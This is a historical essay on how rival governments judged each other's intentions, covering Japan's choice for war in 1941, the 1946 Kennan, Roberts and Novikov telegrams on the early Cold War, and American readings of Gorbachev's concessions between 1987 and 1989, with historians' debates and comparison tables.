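Grew, Hornbeck and Acheson were broadly right about what Japan wanted. Its leaders meant to keep their gains in China and dominate South-East Asia, and by the autumn of 1940 they had plans to take Singapore, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, if possible without fighting the United States. On the three-step scale Japan was expansionist, though fear for its supplies was a large part of the motive. It chose opportunistically when and where to move.

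Acheson believed that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking America. He was right about how the war would end, but he misjudged what Japan would do because he assumed its leaders would compare war with peace as they had known it, which the embargo had already ended.

An invented example shows the mistake. Suppose Japanese ministers value peace with trade flowing at 60, a successful limited war at 100 and defeat at 0, and think they have a one-in-five chance of success. War then has an expected value of 20, so they stay at peace. Now suppose an embargo reduces the value of peace to 10. The ministers still expect to lose a war, but it has become the better choice. American warships could help deter Japan by reducing the expected value of war, but the embargo undermined that deterrence by reducing the value of peace.

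Japan's naval tonnage was 70% of America's in late 1941, and its planners correctly projected from the two countries' shipbuilding programmes that this would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Ministers who thought war was inevitable therefore had a strong reason to want it early.

In early November 1941, Grew cabled that Japan might make an "all-out, do-or-die attempt" to free itself from embargoes rather than yield. He did not need secret information to see this risk. He and Hornbeck had much the same news and agreed about Japanese ambitions, but Hornbeck expected Japan to yield under the same pressure.

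Pressure might still have worked if it had come with a tolerable alternative for Tokyo or a clear threat. At Placentia Bay, Churchill proposed that both governments warn Japan that any further encroachment in the south-west Pacific could lead to war. Roosevelt gave the Japanese ambassador a vaguer warning because he knew he could not promise what Congress would do. Tokyo therefore faced the full embargo without being told plainly what would bring America into a war.

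### Could the war have been avoided?

Scholars debating whether the embargo provoked the war disagree about whose policy it was. Jonathan Utley, in *Going to War with Japan* (1985), emphasizes the role of officials who turned a flexible freeze into a total one, and holds that nobody in Washington wanted war that autumn. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Craft of International History* (2006), doubts that subordinates could have run such an important policy for months against the president's wishes, and thinks Roosevelt understood where it was leading. Roosevelt's earlier warnings about the Dutch East Indies support Trachtenberg's view that the president knew the danger, but they aren't evidence that he welcomed it. A president who wanted to fight Germany had an obvious reason to avoid a second enemy.

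It is harder to tell whether Japan would have advanced south without the embargo. Michael Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), traces the conflict to army officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan must control its own raw materials. Their search for self-sufficiency led them into China, where the fighting used up so much material that Japan depended even more on America. On this account, the embargo brought on a crisis that Japanese policy had been building toward for years. Robert Butow, writing in *Prologue* in 1996, also rejects the claim that the freeze and the Hull note explain Tokyo's decision. The July conference partly supports both historians, because it accepted the risk of war before Roosevelt froze Japanese assets.

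Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), puts more weight on the choice Japan faced after July. He describes a long, painful debate between two repugnant alternatives rather than a rush to national suicide, and considers the decision rational by the usual standards. The records of the autumn conferences support this view. Konoe was still seeking a summit in September and Nagano still spoke of avoiding war if possible, which would make little sense if the July decision had settled everything.

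Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that states fight over trade when they expect to lose it, and that by late 1941 Japan did. He adds that Roosevelt needed the Soviet Union to survive the German invasion, and that a Japan at peace in the Pacific would have been free to attack Siberia. If that was a leading reason for the hard line, Washington accepted a greater danger of Japanese attack in the south to prevent one in the north, and misjudged Japan's response less badly than it seems. Record mentions evidence for such a motive, but Roosevelt's first plan, to let some oil through, suggests that it was not his only one.

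Record writes that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, but also that it might well have been avoided if Washington had accepted some Japanese control of Manchuria and north China. Both statements can be true if no American government was likely to accept this and no Japanese government was likely to withdraw. The disagreement predated the embargo, which limited the time left to resolve it.

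A truce in November 1941 might have delayed the war. Both of Roosevelt's service chiefs favoured one, and Sir Robert Craigie, the British ambassador in Tokyo, later maintained that a compromise over southern Indochina could have prevented war at that point. Even a three-month truce would have lasted past 5 December, when the Soviet army began to drive the Germans back from Moscow. Japan's leaders had planned for a long European war, but one Germany could still win, and news of the German retreat might have led them to judge their own chances differently.

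## The Kennan and Novikov telegrams and the early Cold War

Pearl Harbor made the United States and the Soviet Union allies, but once Germany and Japan had surrendered they began to quarrel over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey. In 1946 each government received a long telegram from its embassy in the other's capital, explaining what the other wanted. George Kennan in Moscow described Soviet leaders who believed they could never live permanently at peace with the United States. Nikolai Novikov in Washington described American leaders who wanted to dominate the world. *Origins of the Cold War* (Jensen 1993) prints the two telegrams together with a British one. The American and Soviet telegrams are only partly alike, though people who read them side by side often see a mirror image, with each rival describing the other in nearly the same hostile terms. Novikov was also probably writing what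 his superiors had told him to write.

### Kennan's explanation of Soviet hostility

On 9 February 1946 Stalin said in a speech that capitalism had caused the world war, and some Americans took this to mean that he expected another. Washington asked its Moscow embassy for an explanation. According to the historian Mark Lawrence, in *After WWII*, officials wanted to know why the Soviet government would not cooperate with American plans for the postwar order. Kennan replied on 22 February with a five-part telegram of more than 5,000 words (*George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'*, 1946).

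Kennan began with official Soviet doctrine, which held that the country lived in a hostile "capitalist encirclement" and that permanent peaceful coexistence was impossible. He thought the war had disproved this, since capitalist states had fought alongside the Soviet Union instead of uniting against it. Soviet leaders had revived the doctrine anyway, so he looked for its cause inside Russia. He argued that Russian rulers had first feared nomads on an open plain and later the more advanced societies of the West. They also sensed that their rule was archaic and would compare badly with Western governments, so they feared contact with foreigners as well as attack. Marxism suited them because it justified both their fear of the outside world and their dictatorship.

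If Kennan was right, Washington could do little to reassure Soviet leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations page *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* presents his argument as an attack on the belief that economic and diplomatic incentives would improve Soviet behaviour. Kennan accepted that Soviet leaders wanted security, but thought they sought it only through the "total destruction of rival power". He also treated their fear as groundless, dismissing talk of Western intervention as "sheerest nonsense". He wrote this six months after Hiroshima, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and he did not mention them.

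The last part of the telegram is much calmer. Kennan wrote that Soviet power, unlike Hitler's, was "neither schematic nor adventuristic". He said it had no fixed plans, avoided unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He added that the West was still far stronger, and that nobody knew whether the Soviet system could survive Stalin's death, since Lenin's had disrupted it for fifteen years. He was convinced that the West could solve the problem without a general war. He advised his government to study the Soviet Union calmly, educate the public about it, deal with America's own social problems and offer other countries a more constructive picture of the future. He did not ask for rearmament, and he did not use the word "containment" publicly until an article of July 1947.

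Kennan called the Soviet leadership a force "committed fanatically" to disrupting American society, which suggests an expansionist power. But he also described it as opportunistic, advancing where it met little resistance and stopping where resistance was strong. A reader could therefore use the telegram to support either patience or a crusade against the Soviet Union. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) credits it with strengthening a tendency towards firmness already developing in Washington, but adds that American policy continued to drift for the rest of 1946.

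### Roberts and the British reading

Frank Roberts, the British minister in Moscow, was running his embassy at the same time. The Kennan Institute's *Kennan, Roberts, and the Special Relationship* describes how he and Kennan became friends in Lisbon in 1943 and shared their ideas in Moscow. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, asked Roberts in March whether Britain faced a permanent gale or a short squall. Roberts answered in a series of despatches and telegrams.

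*Extract from memo from Frank Roberts, British Ambassador in Moscow* (1946) traces Soviet policy to the "constant striving for security of a State with no natural frontiers". This resembles Kennan's account, but Roberts was more willing to grant that Soviet fear had causes outside Russia. He cited the foreign intervention after 1917 and pointed out that Western leaders still feared communism.

British intelligence had suggested that Soviet intentions might be defensive although Soviet tactics would be offensive. Roberts (1946), in *Telegram from Chargé d'Affaires of the United Kingdom in the USSR*, doubted that the distinction was useful. Roberts thought the Soviet Union had interests everywhere and plans for most eventualities, and would press, adapt or shelve each plan depending on circumstances. It expected to win in the long run and did not need to hurry. If Roberts was right, officials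 might try to work out whether a particular Soviet move was offensive or defensive when Moscow itself had not decided.

Roberts suggested that London rest its policy on five assumptions:

- The Soviet Union was still expanding, though not yet beyond areas where Russia had interests before the revolution.
- Its long-term ambitions endangered vital British interests.
- It put security first and would not risk a serious conflict, "except as the result of a miscalculation of forces".
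- Britain could reconcile its interests with Soviet ones, though with difficulty, if it combined strength with patience and avoided sabre-rattling.
- Without a common enemy such as Germany, a crisis would not automatically bring the two countries together.

Roberts expected Moscow to avoid a major war at least until it had completed its new five-year plan. Soviet industry would not regain even its 1940 output before 1948, and Stalin had said that overtaking America would take three or more such plans. But Roberts said he would change his mind if Britain and the United States did not stay strong, or if Soviet leaders came to believe they must fight now or face a stronger coalition later. He thought the second danger unlikely, but it was sensible to watch for because the same belief had helped persuade German leaders to go to war in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941.

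Officials in London drew harsher conclusions. Thomas Brimelow of the Foreign Office took up Roberts's comparison of the Soviet advance to a man eating an artichoke leaf by leaf, and concluded that Britain would lose one position after another unless it resisted. Warner's paper *The Soviet Campaign Against This Country and Our Response to It* (1946) followed on 2 April, and scholars treat it as a sign that the Foreign Office's attitude had hardened. But Bevin also heard Roberts's advice to be patient. *What's the Context?* (2016), a British government history blog, suggests that Roberts wanted to understand the Soviet Union in order to work with it, whereas Kennan did so in order to counter it, though it calls this an over-simplification.

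Roberts later recalled that he and Kennan had been in "constant consultation", so his agreement with Kennan is not fully independent support. Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister thinks it 50% likely that Moscow is a long-term adversary, and that a good diplomat is twice as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. One such report raises the minister's estimate to 67%. A second report would raise it to 80% if the second diplomat had reached the same view alone, but would leave it at 67% if he had simply adopted his friend's view. Roberts's report should probably raise it to somewhere in between, because he read the Soviet press and met Soviet officials himself.

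### Novikov's telegram and Molotov's pencil

Novikov had hoped for an academic career and repeatedly refused a post in the foreign ministry, according to *Reluctant Diplomat* (Kubyshkin and Kurilla, 2024). He joined the ministry in 1938, when Stalin's purges had left it short of staff. He became ambassador in Washington in April 1946, after running the embassy for much of the previous year and a half.

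Novikov's telegram of 27 September was at least partly the work of Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister. Nuremberg Media's *Novikov Note Received From the Soviet Embassy in the USA* (2021) cites Novikov's memoirs for the claims that Molotov had him write it and that it served to justify a harder policy towards America. The Russian historian Vladimir Pechatnov agrees that Molotov ordered and controlled the text. Molotov underlined phrases in the surviving copy, including those about world domination, overseas bases and war against the Soviet Union.

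Novikov may not have believed everything in his telegram. Kubyshkin and Kurilla note that he mentioned it only in passing in his memoirs. In the spring of 1947 he told an audience in Miami that the shadow over relations did not reflect the real state of affairs between the two peoples. But ambassadors are expected to give reassuring speeches, so the speech is weak evidence of his private opinion. Moscow dismissed him that October, and he left diplomacy for academic and literary work.

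Because Molotov ordered Novikov's telegram, it is poor evidence of what an experienced observer in Washington would have concluded about America, and better evidence of what Molotov thought, or at least wanted his colleagues to think. It also supports Kennan's doubt that Stalin received "anything like an objective picture of outside world", since a minister was telling his ambassador what to report.

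Lawrence also claims that Soviet leaders had obtained Kennan's telegram through intelligence channels, and that Novikov "quickly set to work" on a reply. If so, some of the resemblance is imitation. A leak is quite possible, since Moscow had well-placed spies, including Donald Maclean at the British embassy in Washington. But Lawrence cites no source for the claim. Novikov's telegram also came seven months after Kennan's, which is slow for a reply, and it did not answer any of Kennan's arguments about Russian insecurity.

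### What Novikov reported

In *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, Novikov (1946) attributed American policy to "monopoly capital". He argued that the war had removed Germany and Japan as rivals and weakened Britain, and that a ruined Europe needed American goods and loans, which would give American firms control over its economies. He wrote that some Americans had also expected the war to leave the Soviet Union so weak that it would have to beg for aid. Instead, the Soviet Union had armies in Germany and friendly governments along its borders, which in his view made it an obstacle to the United States.

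Novikov distinguished the followers of Franklin Roosevelt, who had wanted to cooperate with Moscow, from the "reactionary" circles around Harry Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes. Henry Wallace, the most prominent critic of the harder policy, had just left the cabinet, and Novikov took this as proof that Roosevelt's side had lost.

Most of Novikov's evidence was military. He cited American plans for 228 bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and 258 in the Pacific, many of them thousands of miles from American territory. The army and navy would receive $13 billion in the 1946–47 budget, more than ten times as much as in 1938. American warships were visiting Turkey and Greece. He concluded that the most warlike Americans were planning a war against the Soviet Union for world domination, though he thought nobody could yet say when it would come.

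Novikov also gave a less alarming explanation of the war talk in American newspapers. He wrote that it was meant primarily to frighten the Soviet Union into making concessions, and that it also helped persuade a tired public to pay for large armed forces. Politicians who exaggerate a danger to win a budget vote are not necessarily planning a war. But Novikov cited the same newspapers as evidence that America was preparing to fight, and he did not ask which explanation fitted them better.

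### Where the mirror image holds

| Subject | Kennan on the Soviet Union | Novikov on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source of hostility | The rulers' insecurity and their need to justify a dictatorship | Monopoly capital, and the defeat of Roosevelt's followers |
| Goals | More Soviet power wherever possible; a weak and divided West | World domination; no Soviet influence in neighbouring countries |
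| Methods | Military industry, pressure on Iran and Turkey, foreign communist parties | Bases, loans, oil concessions, blocs in the United Nations, a revived Germany |
| Weaknesses | Inferior strength, an untested succession, a party that no longer inspires | Rivalry with Britain, especially in the Middle East |
| Value of agreements | Russian rulers never seek security in "compacts and compromises" | Washington has dropped great-power cooperation; its deals with Britain will not last |
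| Policy advised | Firmness, Western unity, public education, reform at home | None |

Kennan and Novikov both attributed the rival's hostility to its domestic system and almost none of it to their own government. Each expected the other side to use the United Nations only for its own advantage. Kennan did not consider how American bases might look from Moscow. Novikov described the governments the Red Army had helped install in Eastern Europe as democratic, and saw only one reason Americans might object to them.

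Kennan and Novikov disagreed most about war. Kennan thought Soviet leaders were cautious and wanted to avoid one, and he contrasted them with Hitler. Novikov thought American leaders were preparing for one and hoped to have Germany on their side. Kennan also explained why a Soviet official might sincerely believe the party line, whereas Novikov attributed no fears to the Americans. But Novikov's account was more hopeful in one respect, because he blamed American policy on a faction that had recently gained influence and might lose it, while Kennan traced Soviet behavior to centuries of Russian history.

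Kennan had also described Soviet beliefs accurately. He reported that Moscow considered the conflict between Britain and America the greatest in the capitalist world. Novikov expressed the same belief when he wrote that agreements between the two countries could not last and predicted that they would clash over Middle Eastern oil. Britain and America did quarrel over Palestine, but within three years both had joined NATO.

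The two governments thought most alike about how the other would respond to pressure. Kennan wrote that Soviet power was "highly sensitive to logic of force". Pechatnov's *The Allies are Pressing on You to Break Your Will*, as quoted by Jervis, concludes from Stalin's letters to Molotov in the autumn of 1945 that Stalin thought the British and Americans "understand only the language of firmness and strength". Stalin told Molotov that the Soviets would achieve nothing serious if they gave in to intimidation or showed uncertainty.

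Both sides could find evidence for this belief. In December 1946 the wartime allies agreed on peace treaties with Italy, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland. Molotov (1946), in *From a telegram by the Minister for Foreign Affairs of the USSR*, told Stalin that all the essential clauses were acceptable, which counts against the idea that Moscow saw no value in compromise. But in LSE's translation of a circular to Soviet ambassadors (1946), the foreign ministry said that the Anglo-American bloc "had to retreat under our pressure", and noted that Bulgaria's reparations had fallen from 125 million to 70 million. A British diplomat might have thought he was meeting Moscow halfway, but the circular gave Soviet ambassadors evidence that holding firm worked.

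Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, similarly warned an American reporter in 1946 that Moscow would respond to Western concessions with further demands.

### How far Stalin's conduct fits

Soviet policy in Eastern Europe is weak evidence about Stalin's wider aims. By 1948, Communists controlled Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet government would have wanted obedient neighbours whether it feared Germany, which had invaded in both world wars, or planned to advance further. Roosevelt had been willing to accept loose Soviet control that left these countries some freedom, similar to what Finland later had. Jervis doubts that such an arrangement could have lasted, because most people in these countries disliked the Soviet Union and Stalin would not tolerate dissent.

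Iran and Turkey are better tests, because neither lay on Germany's route to Russia. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war, and Moscow had promised to withdraw them by 2 March 1946. They stayed until May, protecting a separatist government. By then Iran had complained to the United Nations and offered Moscow an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused. Moscow also demanded territory and military bases from Turkey, but dropped the demands after Turkey refused and American warships arrived.

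Jervis considers the innocent explanations that Stalin wanted only oil in Iran, as the Western powers did, and some mixture of security and the old tsarist borders in Turkey. Roberts reported in *Telegram from the British embassy in Moscow to the Foreign Office* (April 1946) that Soviet security worries now centred on the southern frontier. But Jervis thinks that success in either country would probably have led to further Soviet gains, and that Stalin could hardly have missed this. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet colleagues that these "short-sighted policies" had pushed Turkey and Iran into siding with America and Britain. He did not say whether the mistake was wanting influence there or demanding it so crudely.

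Stalin's retreats fit Kennan's prediction, but a government with modest aims would have retreated too. In Greece, Stalin gave the communists little help, but Jervis finds that he mainly held back where he expected a strong Western response. This is slight evidence that he was weighing the risks rather than satisfied with what he had.

In Germany, too, Stalin took risks but limited them. In June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, he closed the land routes to West Berlin. But he did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade eleven months later. Jervis disputes the common assumption among historians that whoever divided Germany started the Cold War. He argues that both superpowers feared a united Germany that might obtain nuclear weapons and side with their rival, and that the division gave each something to protect.

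Korea is the hardest case to explain by a desire for security. In early 1950 Stalin approved Kim Il Sung's plan to conquer the South, on the understanding that Soviet troops would not do the fighting. He had some reason to believe the Americans would stay out, since they had withdrawn their troops and publicly left Korea outside their defence line in Asia, but they intervened within days of the invasion. Kennan's claim that Moscow avoided unnecessary risks holds only if Stalin is the judge of which risks were necessary, and that would give neighbouring countries little reassurance. Roberts had described the danger better when he made an exception for miscalculation.

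### How far American conduct fits

Novikov's figures on American arms are misleading mainly because he compared them with those for 1938. Military spending had fallen from about $83 billion in the last year of the war to the $13 billion he quoted, and the armed forces were shrinking from some 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. He treated the draft law of 1946 as a step towards war, but Congress let it lapse the following March. The bases he cited were real, and some put Soviet territory within reach of American bombers. Washington wanted them partly because Pearl Harbor had shown that an attack could cross an ocean, but a Soviet general who knew this would still have had to plan for the bombers.

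The same problem arose with the atomic bomb. American officers began drawing up plans to bomb Soviet cities if war came, but in mid-1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, and it did not use its monopoly to attack. Still, Stalin could hardly have felt safe while only capitalist countries knew how to build the bomb. Jervis thinks the United States could have done more to ease Soviet fears, but he cannot imagine any reasonable step, including the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, that would have persuaded Stalin to do without a bomb.

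After the Second World War, Western leaders feared that hungry and demoralised voters in Western Europe would turn to communist parties, or that those parties would take power amid the unrest. They did not really fear a Red Army invasion until the Korean War. In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered aid to rebuild Europe, including the Soviet Union and its neighbours. Kennan, who by then headed the State Department's planning staff, expected Moscow to refuse.

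Molotov took a large team of advisers to Paris to discuss the Marshall Plan, which suggests that the Soviet government had not yet decided against it. Novikov had already warned him that the plan would produce a West European bloc directed against the Soviet Union. Molotov walked out when it became clear that the Americans wanted a joint European programme rather than separate loans. Moscow then made Poland and Czechoslovakia decline as well.

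Moscow was right that the Marshall Plan would tie Western Europe together and that American money would weaken the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. Novikov's explanation was that American firms needed markets to conquer, which left out the fear that had prompted the offer. Historians often say the plan frightened Stalin badly, but Jervis notes a 1948 speech in which Stalin did not express that fear.

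American aims did become more ambitious. The first official statement of American objectives in the Cold War, a 1948 National Security Council paper quoted by Jervis, called for the United States to reduce Soviet "power and influence" until they no longer threatened other countries, and to bring about a basic change in how Moscow conducted its foreign relations. Washington pursued these goals through covert action and psychological warfare, with little success. Jervis considers the motives defensive, but says the American habit of exploiting opportunities was indistinguishable from expansionism in its effects.

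Novikov was therefore wrong that Washington was planning a war for world domination, but partly right that it wanted to push back Soviet influence. American policy also later matched his warning about Germany, as West Germany rearmed and joined the Western alliance in 1955. But no plan to rearm Germany against Moscow existed in 1946. Western governments came to support rearmament largely because the Korean War had alarmed them, and Stalin helped to create the conditions for it.

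### Why historians disagree

Historians have argued for decades about which government caused the Cold War. Traditional historians blamed Soviet expansionism. Revisionists, writing mostly from the 1960s on, blamed American capitalism and its need for open markets, as Novikov had. When parts of the Soviet archives opened after 1990, scholars could compare what Stalin said in public with what he wrote to Molotov.

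John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), concluded that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ruled. His first book, in 1972, had put more emphasis on the domestic pressures on American policy. Pechatnov also thinks the spirit of confrontation came largely from Stalin. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, in *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), describe Soviet leaders who combined the habits of an empire with a belief in world revolution. In their account, Stalin did not want a confrontation with the West, but he and Molotov were poor judges of which actions were risky.

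Vojtech Mastny's *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity* (1996) centres on Stalin's craving for security, which Mastny argues was too great for anyone to have satisfied. His argument supports Kennan's. He also takes seriously the possibility that a tougher Western policy would have achieved more.

In *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), Melvyn Leffler argues that American officials were frightened too, less by the Soviet army than by the prospect that Moscow would profit from economic collapse in Europe and Asia. They sought overwhelming power because they thought the American system would not survive in a hostile world. Leffler considers much of this reasonable. Marc Trachtenberg replies that Leffler understates both the Soviet threat and how strong the Americans believed the Soviet Union to be.

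These accounts conflict less than their labels suggest, because Leffler explains why Americans wanted so much power, while Gaddis explains why even a more restrained America would have had trouble with Stalin. Jervis observes that documents about Soviet motives cannot refute the revisionists' claims about American ones.

### Was it a security dilemma?

In his 2001 essay, Jervis mostly does not find a security dilemma in the Cold War, although he did more than anyone to develop the idea. Francis Gavin recalls in *Introduction* that he was stunned when he realized this. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis acknowledges that he gave different answers over the years about whether the Cold War was a security dilemma.

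He first asks what the archives should contain if the Cold War was a security dilemma. Leaders on both sides would have believed they were defending the existing order. They would have regretted the conflict, looked for ways to reduce it, and held back chiefly because they feared the other side would exploit them. If each side could have read the other's files, most of the conflict would have disappeared.

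The Americans come fairly close to this description. They were ahead in 1945 and would gladly have frozen the world as it stood. Stalin does not fit it, because he thought that specific, hard-fought agreements were possible but ruled out good relations, and he needed foreign enemies to justify his power at home. His successors wanted a calmer world, but still believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When John Kennedy complained to Khrushchev at Vienna in 1961 that Moscow was trying to eliminate free systems, Khrushchev replied that communism would triumph because of historical development. Given that belief, a promise to respect the status quo made little sense to him.

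Jervis accepts that the United States and the Soviet Union may have been in what he calls a "deep" security dilemma. In an ordinary one, better information and some courage could restore trust. In a deep one, diplomats have no major opportunities to miss. Both sides might give up expansion if they could be safe, but something other than mistrust prevents it, such as unstable countries between them or incompatible social systems.

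Jervis finds the ordinary kind in parts of the later Cold War. The outlines of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate existed by the early 1950s, but the two sides took more than twenty years to formalise it. After the mid-1960s each side built nuclear weapons mainly because it feared falling behind. Soviet leaders also kept an army in Europe that looked ready to attack, although Jervis sees no sign that they seriously considered an unprovoked attack after 1950.

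Jervis's argument is weaker on Soviet fear in the 1940s. He reasons that in a true security dilemma fear would have made Moscow more belligerent, whereas Stalin's fear of war made him more careful. But a frightened government can be both careful about war and harsh towards its neighbours, as Stalin was in Eastern Europe. Much of Jervis's evidence for Soviet ideology also comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons and far more confidence than Stalin had in 1946.

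On the three-step scale, Stalin was opportunistic. He was eager for gains and poor at judging when he was alarming people. Kennan's passage on Soviet caution describes him better than the one on fanaticism. The United States began as a status quo power in most places but had become opportunistic towards the Soviet sphere by 1948. Both governments acted out of fear, but neither recognised much of it in the other.

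### What the Soviet archives settled

Scholars have found no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, let alone a nuclear first strike on the United States. Western governments that prepared for such an attack therefore overestimated the threat, although most of their leaders had not expected one before the Korean War. The documents confirm Stalin's part in the invasion of South Korea, which Moscow had denied. His private letters express much the same suspicion of the West as Soviet propaganda, so the propaganda at least partly reflected what he believed.

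Historians have learned less from the archives about what Stalin feared, how much, and when. Official Soviet assessments of the Western threat are often vague, and subordinates wrote what their superiors wanted, as Novikov did in his telegram. Historians therefore need to establish who ordered an alarming report before treating it as evidence of Soviet fear.

The documents also cannot establish what Stalin would have done if the Americans had been more generous. Jervis finds no sign in them that Stalin would have reciprocated, but governments seldom write down how they would respond to offers they do not expect.

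## Soviet and American readings of each other, 1981–1991

Between 1987 and 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, announced a cut of half a million troops, and gave up Soviet control of Eastern Europe. If American leaders could not learn from this that Soviet aims had changed, great powers can probably never recognize such a change in each other. This makes the case the strongest test of reassurance theory. The test is imperfect because the Soviet Union was also getting weaker, and a weak state may retreat whatever its aims.

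### The war scare

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them to look for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights burning late in Western defence ministries. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

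Scholars and officials still dispute how frightened Moscow was. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board criticised that estimate and thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Moscow knew Able Archer was an exercise and that much of the scare is a later myth. The KGB's reports do not settle the dispute, because some officers abroad reported alarming signs they did not believe, knowing headquarters wanted them.

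Soviet leaders could have feared an eventual first strike without expecting one that November. Blanton, in *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989*, calls fear of a Western first strike the core Soviet insecurity of the Cold War, and thinks the American build-up under Jimmy Carter and Reagan looked to Moscow like preparation for one. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody there intended to attack.

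### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Yarhi-Milo judges that his proposals of 1985 and 1986 gave up too little to reveal much about his intentions. At first he would accept limits on missiles in Europe only if the deal also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) dates his first large concession to February 1987, when he dropped that condition. He later agreed to scrap the SS-23, a missile his army had only just deployed.

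Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* notes that the agreement also let each side's inspectors into the other's missile facilities for the first time. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Washington had proposed such a ban years earlier, and according to Blanton, American hardliners had backed it because they were sure Moscow would refuse. But the treaty removed American Pershing II missiles that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes, so even an aggressive Soviet government had a reason to sign.

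The withdrawal from Afghanistan, where more than 14,000 Soviet soldiers had died, is harder to explain as a bargain. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze privately told Secretary of State George Shultz in September 1987 that the troops would leave, and Gorbachev announced it in February 1988. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The chief of the general staff stepped down at the same time.

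In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Under the Brezhnev Doctrine, announced in 1968, Moscow had claimed that it could use force to keep the region communist, but the roughly half a million Soviet troops there stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev met President George H. W. Bush at Malta in December. American Diplomacy's *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (2024), an American diplomat's recollection, reports that Gorbachev promised not to intervene in Eastern Europe and Bush promised not to "take advantage" of his restraint. Three weeks later, with fighting in Romania, Bush's secretary of state said on television that Washington would not object if Soviet troops went in to help the rebels. Moscow declined. A Soviet deputy foreign minister told the American ambassador that Washington could have the Brezhnev Doctrine as a gift, noting that American troops had just invaded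 Panama.

| Act | What it cost Gorbachev | Whom it moved | Who stayed doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | More than twice as many missiles as America gave up; foreign inspectors on Soviet soil | Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider | Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until November 1987; intelligence estimates, which treated arms control as a ploy against NATO |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, from spring 1988 | An admission of failure; an ally left to fight alone | Reagan and Shultz concluded that the Brezhnev Doctrine was dead | Weinberger; the estimates, which still called Gorbachev's policy tactical |
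| Troop cut, December 1988 | About a tenth of his armed forces; the army's goodwill | Reagan was already persuaded | The estimates, which saw no large fall in Soviet strength until late 1989; the incoming Bush administration |
| Restraint in Eastern Europe, 1989 | The buffer Stalin had built | Bush, by December | An estimate written five days after the Berlin Wall fell, which still warned of a possible unprovoked attack |

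### Why the Americans moved at different speeds

Yarhi-Milo found that Reagan, Shultz, Weinberger and the analysts who wrote the intelligence estimates each treated different things as evidence. Shultz started out the least suspicious, and even before 1985 he did not believe that Moscow wanted to dominate the world. Reagan did believe this, and he regarded the Soviet Union as expansionist until mid-1987. His views were at first much closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's, yet he ended up agreeing with Shultz, so their initial opinions alone cannot explain who changed his mind.

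In the spring and early summer of 1988, the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and a Communist Party conference persuaded Reagan and Shultz that Soviet intentions had changed. At the conference, Gorbachev proposed contested elections with secret ballots, term limits, independent courts and freedom of speech. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, read the proposals in advance and told Reagan that this was "a new ball game". When Reagan visited Moscow that spring, he said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another time.

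Reagan also relied heavily on his own impression of Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits between 1985 and 1988. He wrote of a chemistry between them "that produced something very close to a friendship". He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he counted these among the "real deeds" he was seeing from Moscow. A government that wanted to deceive him could easily have made such small gestures. Shultz similarly trusted Shevardnadze's private word that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, months before any did.

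Neville Chamberlain had similarly trusted his impression of Hitler, and it badly misled him. Reagan was not necessarily a better judge of character. He still believed that Soviet aims were expansionist after meeting Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, so liking the man had not been enough to change his view. He changed it when Gorbachev's actions began to match his manner, whereas Chamberlain kept his good opinion of Hitler even when Hitler's actions contradicted it. Yarhi-Milo's account suggests that the meetings may still have made Reagan more willing to take Gorbachev's later actions at face value.

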